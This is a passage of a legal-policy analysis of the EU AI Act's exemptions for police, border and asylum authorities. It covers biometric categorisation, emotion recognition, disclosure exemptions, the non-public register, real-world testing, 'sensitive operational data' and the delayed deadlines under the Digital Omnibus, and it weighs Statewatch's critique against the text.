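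Statewatch prefers the second reading because the Spanish version has *ni* ("nor") where the English has "or", and concludes that law enforcement agencies do not have to comply with the ban. The European Data Protection Supervisor disagrees and warns, in a passage that Jones and Lanneau quote, that the provision "should not be interpreted as a general derogation". On this view, the provision only makes clear that other kinds of categorisation have legitimate purposes.

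The Spanish version makes "categorising" a separate item in the list of things the ban does not cover, which is good evidence for that reading of the grammar. But all language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so one of them can't settle the question, and the grammar doesn't determine how much the separate item covers. The ban concerns systems that categorise *people* individually to infer sensitive traits, whereas the exception refers to categorising *data*. Recital 30 gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example of what remains lawful.

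A detective with lawfully obtained footage of a robbery could therefore filter it for people with red hair. On Statewatch's reading, the same detective could use software to guess which people in a crowd are Muslim or gay without breaching this ban. That reading would remove most of the ban's protection against the police, and the text doesn't have to be read that way. The Supervisor's reading is better, though Statewatch is right that the drafting is poor enough for a police force to try relying on the other.

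### Guidelines and a letter from 23 governments

The Commission published its guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025, so Jones and Lanneau were out of date when they described them as forthcoming in April. The guidelines also can't provide the "definitive explanations" that Jones and Lanneau expected. The Commission said in its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), that the guidelines are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

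According to a summary in eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines treat live identification by police as generally prohibited, with limited exceptions and strict safeguards. They also treat systems that infer traits such as political orientation as prohibited unless EU law demonstrably justifies them. This position is closer to the Supervisor's view than to a blanket exemption for police.

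Governments have kept pressing the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, reported on 28 January that 23 member states had backed a letter asking that the Act's guidelines give specific consideration to police uses such as biometric identification and not undermine law-enforcement capabilities. The letter probably concerned the guidelines on high-risk systems, which the Commission was still drafting, rather than those on the bans. Ireland led the initiative, although Jones and Lanneau report that the country has opted out of the bans on live identification and biometric categorisation where they concern police cooperation.

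Governments have shown less interest in reopening the bans themselves. When the Commission consulted them for its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of those present at the meeting saw no need to amend Article 5. They said it was too early to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and the rules for enforcing them would not apply until 2 August 2026.

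## Emotion recognition and the secrecy allowed to police

Emotion recognition systems infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Parliament wanted Article 5 to ban them in policing, border control, workplaces and education. In the Council of the European Union note of 24 November 2023, the Presidency proposed accepting the ban "only at the workplace and in educational institutions" and treating the other uses as high-risk. The final Article 5(1)(f) follows this proposal, with an exception for medical or safety reasons.

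The Presidency gave no argument for exempting the police beyond the governments' reluctance to accept more bans. Recital 44 of the Act gives two reasons for the remaining ban. The first is that emotion recognition systems are unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be analysing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, whom Jones and Lanneau quote, argued that this imbalance of power "is even more applicable and relevant in the law enforcement context", and that it also exists in border control, migration and asylum.

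Under the Act, a police force generally can't use emotion recognition on its own officers at work, but it may use it on the people they question if another law permits this. That difference is hard to justify. An employee can object to the software or look for another job, while a detained suspect cannot leave and an asylum seeker depends on the officer's decision. Governments could reply that a suspect has a lawyer and eventually a court, but neither makes the software more reliable.

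### What the police need not disclose

Police emotion recognition will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, such as documentation and human oversight, but the police don't have to tell people when they use it. Article 50(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires deployers to inform anyone exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. It exempts systems "permitted by law to detect, prevent or investigate criminal offences", subject to "appropriate safeguards" that the Act doesn't specify.

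The exemption covers only the use of emotion recognition against crime, so border guards who used it to judge whether an asylum seeker's story was credible would have to tell that person they were using it. Jones and Lanneau don't make this distinction when they write that "security authorities" in general need not give the public the information that most deployers must. In a country where unlawful entry is a crime, though, border police could try to rely on the exemption for many of their checks.

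Article 50 has similar exemptions for other kinds of AI. Police can let a chatbot talk to a suspect without revealing that it is a machine, and can leave synthetic images and audio unmarked, if the law authorises this for fighting crime. Jones and Lanneau infer that the police intend to do such things. The exemption alone doesn't prove that, but undercover work is an obvious use, because a fake online profile labelled as AI wouldn't deceive anyone. Article 50(4) also allows police to publish AI-generated text "informing the public on matters of public interest" without disclosing that AI generated it, though it is harder to see why they might need to.

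The Presidency used one sentence to justify almost all the law-enforcement exceptions, saying that the police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". This is a good reason for secrecy during a covert operation, but a weaker one for an ordinary interview, in which the suspect already knows about the camera.

Data-protection law fills part of the gap. The Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, gives people a right to information about how their data is used. Police may delay, restrict or withhold this information, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, but only for as long as this is necessary and proportionate. A suspect might therefore learn about the emotion recognition once the case is over. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates that the AI Act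 does not affect this directive. The only exceptions are the rules on correcting bias and on reusing data in regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for developing AI).

### A register closed to the public

Jones and Lanneau call the Act's secrecy rules a "silicon curtain", and the register of high-risk systems fits that description well. The public can look up most high-risk systems in an EU database. Under Article 49(4), which the European Commission's *Article 49* page reproduces, the systems listed for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a "secure non-public section". Only the Commission and the national supervisory authorities can read it, and even they get a shorter entry than the public gets for other systems, as a comparison with the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows:

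| Who registers | What the non-public entry contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details; the system's name, purpose and status; countries where it is available | The data it uses and how it works; certificate; declaration of conformity; instructions for use |
| Provider that has declared its system not high-risk | Contact details; the system's name, purpose and status | The legal condition the provider relied on |
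| Deployer | Contact details; link to the provider's entry | Summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments |
| Provider testing a system on the public | Contact details; description of the system; whether the test was stopped | Summary of the test plan |

The governments' earlier position had exempted police from registration, so the Presidency was offering Parliament a concession when it proposed the non-public section.

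Jones and Lanneau accept that some details of investigations should stay secret, but they want the public to know which methods the police have. They cite the United States, where police have hidden their use of facial recognition and so kept defendants from challenging the evidence. Entries in the EU register contain nothing about individual investigations, so the governments' reason for secrecy is unconvincing. Publication might show criminals which tools a force owns, which could justify hiding some entries, but Article 49(4) hides all of them.

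Data-protection law does little to limit police secrecy about AI. Police must assess the risks of intrusive processing, and people can ask about their own data, but the directive does not require forces to publish a list of their AI systems.

### Tests, explanations and supervisors

Article 60 lets companies, alone or with a body such as a police force, test listed high-risk systems on the public before putting them on the market. The people tested must normally give informed consent. Police tests can go ahead without it if asking for consent would prevent the test, as it might with a camera system meant for crowds.

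In November 2023 the Presidency proposed that neither these tests nor their outcomes may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and that those people's data must be deleted afterwards. Taken literally, this would bar officers from searching a passer-by because the software on trial flagged him. But people who don't know about a test can't complain if officers break the rule, so much depends on the supervisory authority, which has to approve the plan beforehand. In the 2024 text, an authority that does not reply within 30 days is taken to have approved the plan, unless national law rules this out.

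Jones and Lanneau see no reasonable justification for testing AI on people without their knowledge. They add that leaving the summary out of the register makes supervision harder, although the authority that approved the plan already has it. The police need a legal basis for the data they use in a test, and they may process biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary.

The limits on explanations are less definite. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but EU or national law can make exceptions. In their summary, Jones and Lanneau list explanations among the rights that do not apply to law enforcement. In their detailed analysis they write, more accurately, that governments can create such exemptions. The Presidency did not list the clause allowing exceptions among the law-enforcement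 exceptions and gave no reason for it.

Other law would constrain a government that wanted to deny explanations altogether. In a ruling on airline passenger data, the EU Court of Justice warned that the "opacity" of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a result, and said that people need to understand how such programs work to decide whether to go to court. Jones and Lanneau also rely on the duty to give reasons in Article 41 of the Charter, but by its terms that article binds EU bodies such as Frontex, the border agency, and not national police. People outside the EU, such as visa applicants, can't use Article 86 and would have to rely on data-protection law or the Charter.

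Under Article 78, the information supervisors exchange with one another "shall not cover sensitive operational data" held by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A supervisor that finds a fault in one force's software could therefore describe the fault to its counterpart abroad, but not pass on the case files in which it appeared.

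Jones and Lanneau also exaggerate when they object that police control supervisors' access to technical documentation. When an agency has developed a system itself, the documentation stays on the agency's premises, but supervisors must be able to "immediately access" it on request, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* page shows. The supervisors in this field are the data protection authorities, which keep their own powers to inspect the personal data that police process.

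### Sensitive operational data

The exception for sensitive operational data appears in several other articles. Under Article 26(5), police who discover that a system is dangerous must warn its provider, but may leave such data out of the warning. Under Article 72(2), they may also withhold the data from providers monitoring how their systems perform in use.

In 2025, Jones and Lanneau wrote that it was "unclear when or by whom" the term "sensitive operational data" had entered the text. Their own organisation, Statewatch, had already reported in September 2022, in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology*, that the Czech Presidency had inserted a "specific carve-out for sensitive operational data" into six articles of its third compromise text, including the three that became Articles 26(5), 72(2) and 78. Statewatch asked in that report what would count as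 such data, so the definition may have been added later.

Article 3(38) defines "sensitive operational data" as data related to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise "the integrity of criminal proceedings". Jones and Lanneau complain that this is too vague, and ask whether it includes "sensitive data" under data-protection law, such as information on health or religion. The two categories overlap only incidentally. A witness's address could be sensitive operational data without being sensitive under data-protection law, and the reverse could be true of a suspect's religion.

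In 2022 Statewatch asked a better question, whether the exception covers only data or also the algorithms that use it. The wording favours the narrower reading, that it covers only data. A list of people under surveillance clearly meets both conditions, but the error rate of a facial recognition system isn't data about an operation, and courts need to know it to judge the evidence. The definition also doesn't cover all the work of the agencies that can invoke the exception. Asylum officials can invoke it under Article 78, but an ordinary asylum interview has nothing to do with prosecuting crime.

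Jones and Lanneau also complain that the Act doesn't settle who decides what counts as sensitive operational data. In practice the police decide first, because they hold the data, and "could jeopardise" is a low threshold. A data protection authority can challenge them over a file it has seen, but a provider waiting for a warning about its software can't.

### The police officials who lobbied

In a planning paper, the European Clearing Board took credit for changes to the Council's position on the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the register, listed as the "mandatory publishing" of police AI systems.

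Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, a chapter of the 2025 report, bases its description of the Board on the Board's terms of reference. The heads of the national units that link police forces to Europol, the EU's police agency, created the Board in 2020 on a German initiative. Each EU and Schengen country sends a representative. The Board mainly deals with new tools for investigators, but it can also set up Strategic Groups "to express a law enforcement position" on a subject. Europol's Innovation Lab has to join every such group and offer it a secretariat, so an EU agency was supporting a group that lobbied governments over an EU law.

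The paper's list matches what happened. For example, the Council took police systems out of the register. But France had already proposed this by April 2022, a month before Europe's police chiefs publicly called for exemptions, although private lobbying might have come earlier. Police officers may also advise the ministries that instruct their country's negotiators, so it is hard to separate the Board's influence from ordinary government policy. An amendment drafted by the Board that later appeared in a Council text would be much better evidence.

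### Which rules already apply

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were missing and that some member states had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

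| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for police and other deployers |
| Duties for listed high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cut-off for counting as an older system | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
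| Deadline for AI in large EU databases | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

In December 2026, police therefore have to respect the bans, including the conditions for live facial recognition, and any disclosure duties from which Article 50 doesn't exempt them. The requirements for human oversight and most impact assessments don't apply until a year later.

The start date of the registration duty is unclear. Article 49, which imposes it, is not in the postponed part of the Act, so the duty formally began in August 2026. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk does not take effect until December 2027. A police force could argue that it has nothing to register until then.

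The amendment kept the final deadline for older systems but made more systems count as old. A police force that buys a newly released system in early 2027 now has until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending law extends this to later copies, so a force could buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030. Jones and Lanneau point out that private companies that use older high-risk systems for their own purposes have no final deadline.

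The 2030 deadline for databases covers AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027. The databases include the Schengen Information System, which circulates police alerts; Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; and ETIAS, a travel authorisation system that will use algorithms to profile visitors for security, migration and health risks. The bans in Article 5 still apply to these databases, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, so the summary in *Automating Authority* overstates the exemption when it calls it "total" until 2030. The Commission's original proposal set no final deadline for older database components. The Presidency counted the 2030 date among its safeguards, while describing it to governments as "a very long adaptation period".

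That delay will affect migrants and travellers most. In March 2024 the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes Statewatch, objected that the law created a separate legal regime for police, migration and national-security authorities, which is literally true of registration. The coalition had also tried and failed to extend the ban on predicting crime from a person's profile to immigration, asylum and border control.

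Chris Jones went further in his 2025 analysis with Lanneau, writing that for police and migration authorities "the aim is clearly to reduce oversight and scrutiny". The waivers do reduce oversight compared with what Parliament wanted and what the Act requires of other public bodies. But before the Act, police did not have to enter their AI systems in any EU register, even a secret one.
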